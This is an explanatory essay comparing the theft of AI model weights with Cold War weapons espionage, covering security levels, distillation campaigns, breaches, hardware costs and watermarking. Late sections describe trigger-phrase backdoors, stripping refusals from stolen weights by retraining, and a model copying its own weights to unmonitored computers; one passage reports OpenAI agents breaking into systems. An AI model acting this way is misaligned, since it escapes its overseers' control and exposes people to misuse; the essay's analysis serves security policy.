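Most states that stole weapon designs needed years to turn them into working machines. Some writers on AI expect a model thief to need very little time, because the stolen file is the finished product, and they use the atomic bomb to explain how much that would matter. Others look to the same history for advice on security. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of an unreleased model's weights from a leading AI company.

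### A duplicate of every bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the comparison in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He writes that an adversary who steals a model's weights has matched all the money and talent that went into it. He asks readers to imagine the Nazis getting "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos".

No spy ever delivered a duplicate bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but it still had to make its own plutonium, which a duplicate would have contained. The claim that theft brings immediate equality therefore relies on an imagined case, and the real one was much slower.

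Aschenbrenner did not think the argument applied to the models of 2024. He thought stealing GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI had made it would have done little for China. He worried about a later model that could do AI research itself, because a thief could use such a model to develop its successors, and the American lead would disappear.

In the meantime he ranked algorithmic secrets, the methods for getting a better model out of the same computing power, above weights. He estimates that these methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, so two years of stolen methods would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. He also estimates that American chip export controls perhaps triple Chinese laboratories' computing costs, so on his figures a single year of leaked methods would cancel the controls' effect. The calculation assumes that the Chinese laboratories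 would not have found any of these methods themselves.

Aschenbrenner also gives an example of successful secrecy. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold their results on fission, including Fermi's finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had wrongly rejected graphite and kept looking for heavy water. Aschenbrenner concludes that withholding one fact can keep a rival on the wrong path. But the German project was also short of money and political support, so secrecy doesn't fully explain its failure.

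Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would not. Atomic spies probably saved the Soviet Union eight to twenty months. A theft that saved a rival that much time would use up most of the lead he wants to protect.

### If progress comes mainly from scale

The atomic spies' most valuable delivery was the implosion design, an idea that fitted on paper and that the Soviets lacked. Whether AI has anything similar to steal depends partly on the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing methods will produce far more powerful systems if developers make them large enough. If the hypothesis is right, stolen ideas would help a spy's country little, because its laboratories already know the general method and are short of chips. If progress instead depends on a few new ideas, a spy could memorize the decisive one.

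Aschenbrenner expects developers to run out of training data, after which only new methods will help. This is why he considers secrets so important.

Even if scale is what counts, spies could look for practical details, such as how a company prepares its data or keeps thousands of chips working together. These details are the AI equivalent of McNutt's blueprints of the diffusion plant. Spies would find it harder to steal a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running. The argument that scale makes spying less useful is about stealing ideas. If scale is what counts, finished weights would be worth more to a thief, because they contain the results of computing he could not afford.

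Gordin thinks espionage may have saved the Soviet Union no time, which would weaken any argument about stolen AI models that is based on the espionage at Los Alamos. But Gordin was writing about uranium and Soviet industry, not AI models.

### Los Alamos as a model of security

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, uses the Manhattan Project to examine what protecting a similar AI project would take. A file of weights can run to terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could copy it easily. The commentary cites the fences, separated working groups and monitored mail at Los Alamos, and the FBI checks on the Manhattan Project's nearly 129,000 people. It concludes that an AI project would need even tighter security.

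Los Alamos is weak evidence for these measures, since Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all spied while working there. The commentary acknowledges that people are the most likely source of leaks in any secret project. It also says investigators might be unable to give security clearances to many of the researchers a government would want, because by some measures nearly half of the best ones come from China. The Manhattan Project had a similar difficulty with refugees such as Fuchs.

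The security advice relies on RAND's five levels of protection for weights. The first level should stop amateur hackers, and the fifth should stop the most capable intelligence services. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who work directly with the weights.

Nevo also said that nobody has a way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that outsiders can't extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. A distilled model has its own weights, which reproduce some of the original's behaviour, so the commentary is misleading when it counts distillation as another way of partly reconstructing weights.

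### Unreleased models and the Huawei precedent

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* comes closest to the subject of weapons stolen before they entered service. It argues that the main danger is the theft of unreleased models, which China could use for military purposes or AI research. China could also distil them into smaller, cheaper models to get around the chip shortage caused by export controls.

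The article cites Huawei as a precedent. In 2020, the US Justice Department accused the Chinese telecoms company of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs. The case supports the claim that theft can help a company undersell its rivals, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a stolen model would be useful to an army.

The article also warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American leaders do. It gives no precedent, though Stalin's early knowledge of the Manhattan Project would be a good one.

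The report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with the House's China committee on 20 November also discusses Huawei, as an example of dependence. American phone companies bought cheap Huawei equipment despite warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear the same will happen with cheap Chinese AI models, an argument that doesn't depend on anything having been stolen.

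### What has been taken

Public discussion often uses the word "theft" for four different things:

| Route | What the taker gets | Best-known public case |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The model itself | None confirmed for an unreleased model from a leading company |
| Theft of trade secrets by an employee | Documents on chips, software or methods | Linwei Ding, Google |
| Intrusion into internal systems | Whatever those systems hold | OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 |
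| Distillation | A model's answers, used to train another model | Three Chinese laboratories, disclosed in February 2026 |

The best-known loss of model weights was the 2023 leak of LLaMA, a Meta language model. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and within days somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta had already announced the model and was sharing it, so the leak was very different from the loss of a secret prototype.

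The closest recent case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses and suffered two breaches in October 2026. UNN, citing Bloomberg, reports in *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) that the intruders had in some cases accessed datasets and "partially created" AI models. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) draws on the company's notice, which blames a financially motivated criminal group. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data", but no models. If the intruders copied unfinished models, these probably belonged to Fireworks' customers. Neither article suggests that a leading laboratory had a model stolen.

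In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets. The files he copied described the chips and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A rival could have used the files to build better machines for training, but would still have needed to train a model. Aschenbrenner said the case was probably "the tip of the iceberg", and The Cipher Brief cites it as a reason to protect unreleased models, although Ding was not accused of taking one.

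Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The hacker took design details of the company's technology, but apparently no algorithms or training data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April. The public learned about it from the New York Times more than a year later.

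In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to offer to the public. A group of outsiders gained access anyway and could put questions to the model, but they did not copy it. Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's account that they guessed the model's online address. They also used information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, and access that one of them had as a contractor.

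According to thezvi's *AI #192*, security testers got into Anthropic's staff messaging system, Slack, in October through flaws in other companies' products. The OpenAI AI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

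**Distillation.** Evidence of this route is much stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The figures appear in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Across all three laboratories, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and the services that ran them mixed in unrelated questions to avoid notice. When Anthropic banned some accounts, others replaced them within hours.

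Moonshot concentrated on reasoning and the use of software tools, and MiniMax on programming. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, whose scores could help train its own model. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and get around its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

Anthropic could count the exchanges because its own computers produced every answer. Lockheed had no such record when intruders copied the F-35 files and encrypted them on the way out. But Anthropic can't see what the three laboratories did with the answers, and Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improved the distiller's model.

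It is also unclear whether distillation is legally theft. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and suggests that charges of unauthorised access might fit better because the laboratories used false accounts. It also acknowledges the obvious objection that American companies trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

### What American officials mean by theft

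American accusations against China in 2026 have mostly concerned distillation, although the wording often suggests something more. In April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to Anysphere, which makes programming software, about the "large-scale theft of proprietary capabilities" by a method they called "adversarial distillation".

The language was looser in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American ones on some tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions "because of this theft", according to a CNBC story reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. A headline in TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen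 safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* said the White House had accused China of "stealing from Anthropic". Someone who read only the headline could easily have thought that model weights had been stolen. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) blamed "model distillation, intellectual property theft, and other illicit means", which could include methods other than distillation but doesn't specify any.

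In their November report, the committees wrote that federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee also prepared a classified annex, so the government may know of cases it has not made public.

Witnesses at a hearing on 16 April distinguished distillation from the theft of model weights. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, said leading researchers had told him that Chinese companies were progressing rapidly because of distillation and access to American chips. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described the theft of weights as a future danger. He said AI companies could not protect them "if the CCP decides to steal them", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna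 and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026).

### The letters to the companies

Two groups in Congress have asked AI companies directly about model weights. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies about Chinese espionage (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*). Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) on 30 April, asks each company whether it believes it can "robustly secure model weights" against China and requests an answer by 26 May.

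On 30 September Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking about attempted thefts by any hostile actor and about the companies' defences. He wrote that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that a country's security had never depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. When Alper reported on the letters, neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy had responded to Reuters' requests for comment. Alper's remark that few thefts of weights are known fits the public record, though a successful theft might go unnoticed for years.

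Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, but gave no evidence. Former officials made a more modest claim to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. They said that spies were targeting American laboratories and that the intelligence agencies had not kept pace, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

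On 4 December the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* repeats the report, noting that it relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below the third level. The assessments concern how well the companies could resist a theft, and neither account alleges that a state has stolen their weights.

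## Where does the comparison with AI model weights hold, and where does it break?

No theft of an unreleased model has been confirmed, so the comparison has to be made one property at a time, starting with the properties that decided the outcomes of the weapon cases. The atomic bomb case is a poor guide to how soon a thief could use stolen weights, but a better guide to how much time the theft might save.

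### Nothing to build

The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the implosion bomb in June 1945 but did not have a bomb until August 1949, mainly because it had to make plutonium first. A thief who has a model's weights has nothing to manufacture, but does need chips with enough memory to hold them. We can tell how many from the chips needed to run a published model.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its language model Kimi K2 in July 2025. The weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, stored at one byte each, so the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. According to NVIDIA, its H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and a server holds up to eight H200s. The weights therefore just fit on one full server, which has 1,128 gigabytes. The model uses only 32 billion parameters for any one token, but the selection changes with each token, so the chips have to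 hold all of them.

One server is too tight in practice, because the chips must also store temporary data for every conversation in progress, and long conversations need a lot of it. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, the instructions for a free program that runs models, gives 16 H800 chips, which have less memory, as the smallest set-up for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. A thief with less hardware could shrink the weights by rounding the numbers in them, though this can reduce accuracy somewhat. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, describes a later version stored at roughly half a byte per parameter. It takes up about 594 gigabytes and fits easily on one server.

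Running a model for a few people is much easier than running it for a country. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 128 H200 GPUs with 2,000-token prompts and 100-token answers.

| H200 chips | What they can do with Kimi K2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Hold the one-byte weights, with little room for conversations | Arithmetic from NVIDIA's figures |
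| 16 | Handle 16 long requests at once, writing about 255 tokens a second in total | vLLM's test |
| 128 | Read 224,000 tokens a second and write 288,000 | LMSYS's test |
| About 1,850 | Serve ten million people who each ask for 50 short answers a day | Arithmetic from LMSYS's figures |

The last row is based on the LMSYS test, in which 32 chips each read 7,000 tokens of prompts a second and the other 96 each wrote 3,000 tokens of answers a second. Ten million people asking for 50 answers a day make about 5,800 requests a second. To serve them, the service would have to read 11.6 million tokens a second, which takes about 1,650 chips, and write 580,000, which takes about 190. That is about 230 servers, before allowing for busy hours. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, would need more. LMSYS cites reports that their prompts average 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, although software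 can avoid rereading some of the text.

The 16-chip set-up would be enough for a small intelligence unit or weapons team. In vLLM's test, it wrote 16 answers of about 750 words each in roughly a minute. Renting the chips for a year would cost about $320,000 at the $2.30 per chip per hour that LMSYS assumes. By comparison, RAND puts the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million.

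The best precedent is the finished B-29, which Soviet pilots could fly at once. Stalin needed the whole Tu-4 programme to get more of them, whereas a thief can copy a file of model weights as often as necessary. LMSYS published its results from running Kimi K2 in the same month that Moonshot released the model. None of the weapon cases reached use nearly that quickly.

Kimi K2 came with documentation, though, and LMSYS could reuse software it had already adapted to a similar Chinese model. An unreleased model might have an unfamiliar structure and no instructions. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one contributor points out that a thief with only the weights would still have a list of the blocks of numbers and their sizes, and probably their names. The thief could then try the standard formulas for connecting the layers, one formula at a time, to see which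 gave the best results. Another contributor estimates the effort at anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the structure contains. He notes that programmers struggled to get Gemma, a published Google model, to work properly even with a paper describing it.

An estimate that wide is not much use, but the extreme case is unlikely. According to the same discussion, a thief who can copy the weights can probably also copy some of the code that runs them. Soviet designers, by contrast, had data on the bomb's nuclear charge but had to work out for themselves how to detonate it.

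### Do chips play the part of plutonium?

Chips are like fissile material in some ways. They are hard to make, few companies can make the best ones, and the United States restricts their export. A country that stole a model's weights but had few chips could use the model only on a small scale, just as a country with bomb drawings could not build the bomb without plutonium.

But a thief with too few chips could still run a stolen model, though it would serve fewer people or answer more slowly, whereas a bomb with too little plutonium does not explode. A bomb also destroys its core, while the same chips can run a model for years and then run its successor. Companies also rent out chips, which no one did with plutonium in 1946. At LMSYS's price, all 128 chips in its test would cost about $7,000 a day.

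The minimum hardware needed to run a model also need not grow as fast as the model itself. AMD, a rival chipmaker, reports running the newer Kimi K3, whose file is about 1.56 terabytes, on eight of its own MI355X chips. A shortage of chips would therefore rarely stop a state from using a stolen model, but it would limit how widely the state could use it.

The plutonium comparison fits training the next model better than running a stolen one, because training takes far more computing. A thief with few chips would have a finished model but be unable to improve on it much, so the comparison is most useful for predicting what a thief would do after the first few months.

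### The next model

A thief can learn a model's architecture from its weights, but little about how its developer trained it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that weights alone would give a rival's researchers few insights. The weights do not include the training data, the failed experiments or the software that kept thousands of chips working together.

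Banerjee allows for one exception. If a company trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could question the model about the company's methods. One of his readers doubted this, because current models do not describe how their developers trained them. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they don't know what companies include in the training data.

Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. RAND gives a reason to think the methods are easier to steal. An architecture contains far less information than the weights, more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. The architecture is the closest AI equivalent to the implosion design that Fuchs and Hall described.

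The Soviet team that copied the American bomb could also design its own, which it tested in 1951. Copying was slow partly because the scientists and engineers had to learn so much to do it. A thief can use stolen model weights quickly because copying a file requires learning almost nothing, so the theft will probably teach the thief less than copying the bomb taught the Soviet team.

Israel is the closer precedent for a country without a leading AI company. Israeli engineers built the Nesher from foreign plans, but when they started on the Arieh, they found they didn't know enough to design a modern fighter. If a country without a leading AI company stole a model, it would have one good model, which would slowly go out of date.

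China is in a different position, because its companies already train strong models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A Chinese laboratory with stolen weights would resemble Khariton's team, which could have built a bomb without the stolen design, but not as soon. The laboratory could also use the stolen model to train its own by distillation, without needing fraudulent accounts that the owner could ban.

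### How quickly a stolen model loses value

Atomic spies probably saved the Soviet Union eight to twenty months in building its first atomic bomb, and some historians' estimates reach two years or more. The leading AI model now changes much faster. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By contrast, seventeen models led in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the seventeen, at 98 days.

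A thief who stole the best released model would therefore usually have the best model in the world for less than two months. This figure exaggerates how fast a stolen model loses value, because a model can still be useful after it is overtaken. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Some leaders lost their place to another model from the same company, as o3-pro did to GPT-5 after 58 days.

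A more useful question is how soon the thief could have got an equally good model legally. Many companies publish open models, whose weights anyone can download, and most of the strongest of these companies are Chinese.

| Comparison | Average lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind the best closed ones | 3 months | January 2023 to October 2025 |
| The same | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 |
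| Open models behind closed ones at hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months | From 2023 |

All four rows come from Epoch AI, including the hacking figure, which is from *Open-weight models*. The two results for early 2026 differ because Epoch AI normally counts an open model as caught up once its score is no longer clearly worse than the closed model's, while the stricter test requires a higher score.

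Epoch gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, so the models do worse on private ones. Companies also do not always release their best models, and Epoch cannot score a model without enough public results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This factor is rough because the data come from whatever private tests could be found with moderate effort.

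These figures give an estimate of the time saved. Suppose a thief takes a model three months before its release, and an open model matches it four months after release. The theft has then saved seven months. If public tests miss almost half the gap, the open model takes nearly eight months to catch up, and the theft saves nearly eleven. That is close to the lower end of the range for the atomic spies, although the Soviet Union had to wait four years to benefit and the model thief would benefit at once.

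To keep the advantage, the thief would have to steal again every few months. Banerjee points out that this may be hard, because a company that noticed the first theft would tighten its security, but that weak security might still give the thief many chances. The KGB and GRU had several sources at Los Alamos, but one good description of the bomb was enough to copy it.

### Years of advantage, or not much?

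Sella Nevo of RAND expects theft to be worth more than these figures suggest. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked him whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one less valuable. Nevo thought the question was relevant to competition between countries, but said theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise".

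Nevo's estimate of years is hard to reconcile with a lag of months, at least for China and for anyone content with a published model. It could still be right for a country with no strong laboratory of its own if companies stopped publishing good weights. Without stealing a model, that country would have to catch up alone, which could well take years.

Nevo was more worried about misuse. He said that if a model could help somebody do something terrible, he would not much care that its developer had a better one a few months later. In that respect a dangerous model does resemble the atomic bomb. The copy that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 could have destroyed a city, no matter how much American bombs had improved since 1945.

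This argument is weaker where open models can already do the damage. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker had no need to steal a better model to do this. The argument is stronger for an ability that no published model has, such as reliable help with a biological weapon.

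Banerjee thinks the weights of an ordinary released model are worth little. A state that sold public access to a stolen model would have fewer chips and higher costs than the company it stole from, so it would lose on price. It could try selling the weights to another government, which might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts they are worth that much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

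Banerjee's argument is the more convincing one for a model already on sale, because a buyer could wait a few months and download something similar. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, where his view is much closer to Nevo's and Aschenbrenner's.

### A model that speeds up research

Banerjee imagines a future model, GPT-8, that OpenAI uses internally to make its research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same amount, which he thinks would make it dramatically easier to overtake the leader. The fivefold speedup is only illustrative.

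The effect of a theft on the owner's lead depends on what the rival would have done without the stolen model. Suppose the owner uses the model for six months and does research that would have taken 30 months without it. A rival without the model does six months of research in that time, so the owner's lead grows by 24 months. If the rival steals the model on the first day and also works five times faster, both do 30 months of research and the lead stays the same.

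| Rival's research speed over six months | Research completed | Growth in the owner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, without the theft | 6 months | 24 months |
| Twice normal, with the stolen model but few chips | 12 months | 18 months |
| Five times normal, with the stolen model and enough chips | 30 months | None |

In this example the theft saves up to 24 months. That is about as much as the atomic spies saved, according to the higher estimates, and far more than a seven-week lead suggests. The seven-week figure covers released models, so it doesn't measure the value of a model kept for internal research.

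The theft in this example only stops the lead from growing. For the lead to disappear, as Aschenbrenner fears, the thief would have to work faster than the owner, perhaps by using more chips or by skipping safety tests that the owner pauses to run. Researchers need chips to run many copies of the model and to test the ideas it produces, so a thief short of them would save only six months, as the middle row shows.

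No weapon case is a good precedent for a stolen AI model that could help its owner design the next one. A stolen bomb or B-29 cannot do design work. The nearest equivalent is the Toshiba milling machines that the Soviet Union used to make quiet submarine propellers. Because they were tools for making other things, they were worth more than any single propeller.

### Testing the model and removing its safeguards

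Kurchatov's physicists spent years checking whether their stolen papers were genuine. Someone who steals model weights can load them and ask the model questions with known answers. If the model is on sale, the thief can also compare the stolen copy's answers with those of the public version. The thief would probably detect a forged or damaged file within hours.

Hidden faults are harder to find. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then do something else. The thief's tests would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase, so the thief can quickly learn what the model can do, but not whether it will always do it. In principle, a company could leave such a model where a spy would find it, as Weiss says the Americans did with altered computer chips in the 1980s.

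The thief can also change the model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor customers for misuse. Nevo says neither measure protects stolen weights, because the thief runs the model on private computers and can remove the refusals with further training. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might then use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development.

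Aircraft were much harder to alter than AI models are. Israel's engineers found it difficult to put a new engine into the Mirage, whereas someone who steals a model can retrain it with some example conversations and time on AI chips. The retrained model would be more dangerous than the company's product in one respect, because it would answer requests that the product refuses.

### Recognising a stolen copy

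Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a particular response to a phrase nobody else knows. If a suspicious new model appeared on the internet, the developer could type in the phrase and check for that response to see whether the model was its own.

A second method puts the mark in the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark that records when and where the owner placed a copy, down to the data centre or the server. If every server had its own mark, the owner could trace a recovered copy to the machine it came from. Lockheed had no comparable way to trace its stolen F-35 files and could not tell which ones it had lost.

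The watermark consists of many changes that are each too small to matter. To embed a single yes-or-no mark, the owner secretly picks *R* weights in one layer, randomly decides whether to raise or lower each one, and shifts them all by 6σ/√*R*, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. With 10,000 chosen weights, each one moves by 6% of a standard deviation. To read the mark, the owner adds up the chosen weights, reversing the sign of those that were lowered. The shifts add up to 6σ√*R*, while the weights' original values mostly cancel, leaving about σ√*R* of noise. The mark is therefore about six times as large as the noise, and nobody can read it without knowing which weights to add.

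Brown and colleagues stored a 128-bit record in this way, with extra bits to correct errors, which took about a tenth of a second to compute for one layer. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, about 900,000 words, and recovered the record without a mistake. This is promising, but that is a small amount of training, and they did not test whether the mark would survive deliberate attempts to remove it. An intelligence service that suspected a watermark would try to remove it, for example by adding random changes of its own.

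The owner needs the stolen file to read the watermark, but can use the phrase by querying the model. Both methods therefore work if the thief publishes the weights, but only the phrase works if the thief sells access to the model. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do either, partly because being caught with a stolen American model would be diplomatically damaging. It would more probably run the model inside a closed network, where neither method works.

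Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, if its goals differed from its developer's and it copied its weights to unmonitored computers. Investigators would then have no foreign agent to look for, and the sources that exposed the weapon spies, such as decrypted cables or a defector, would probably not help.

A stolen weapon was easier to notice in use than a stolen AI model. The Soviet test of August 1949 at least showed the Americans that they had lost their nuclear monopoly. A stolen model running in a closed building gives no such signal. The original owner might notice only that a rival's research was going unexpectedly well, which could have many other causes.
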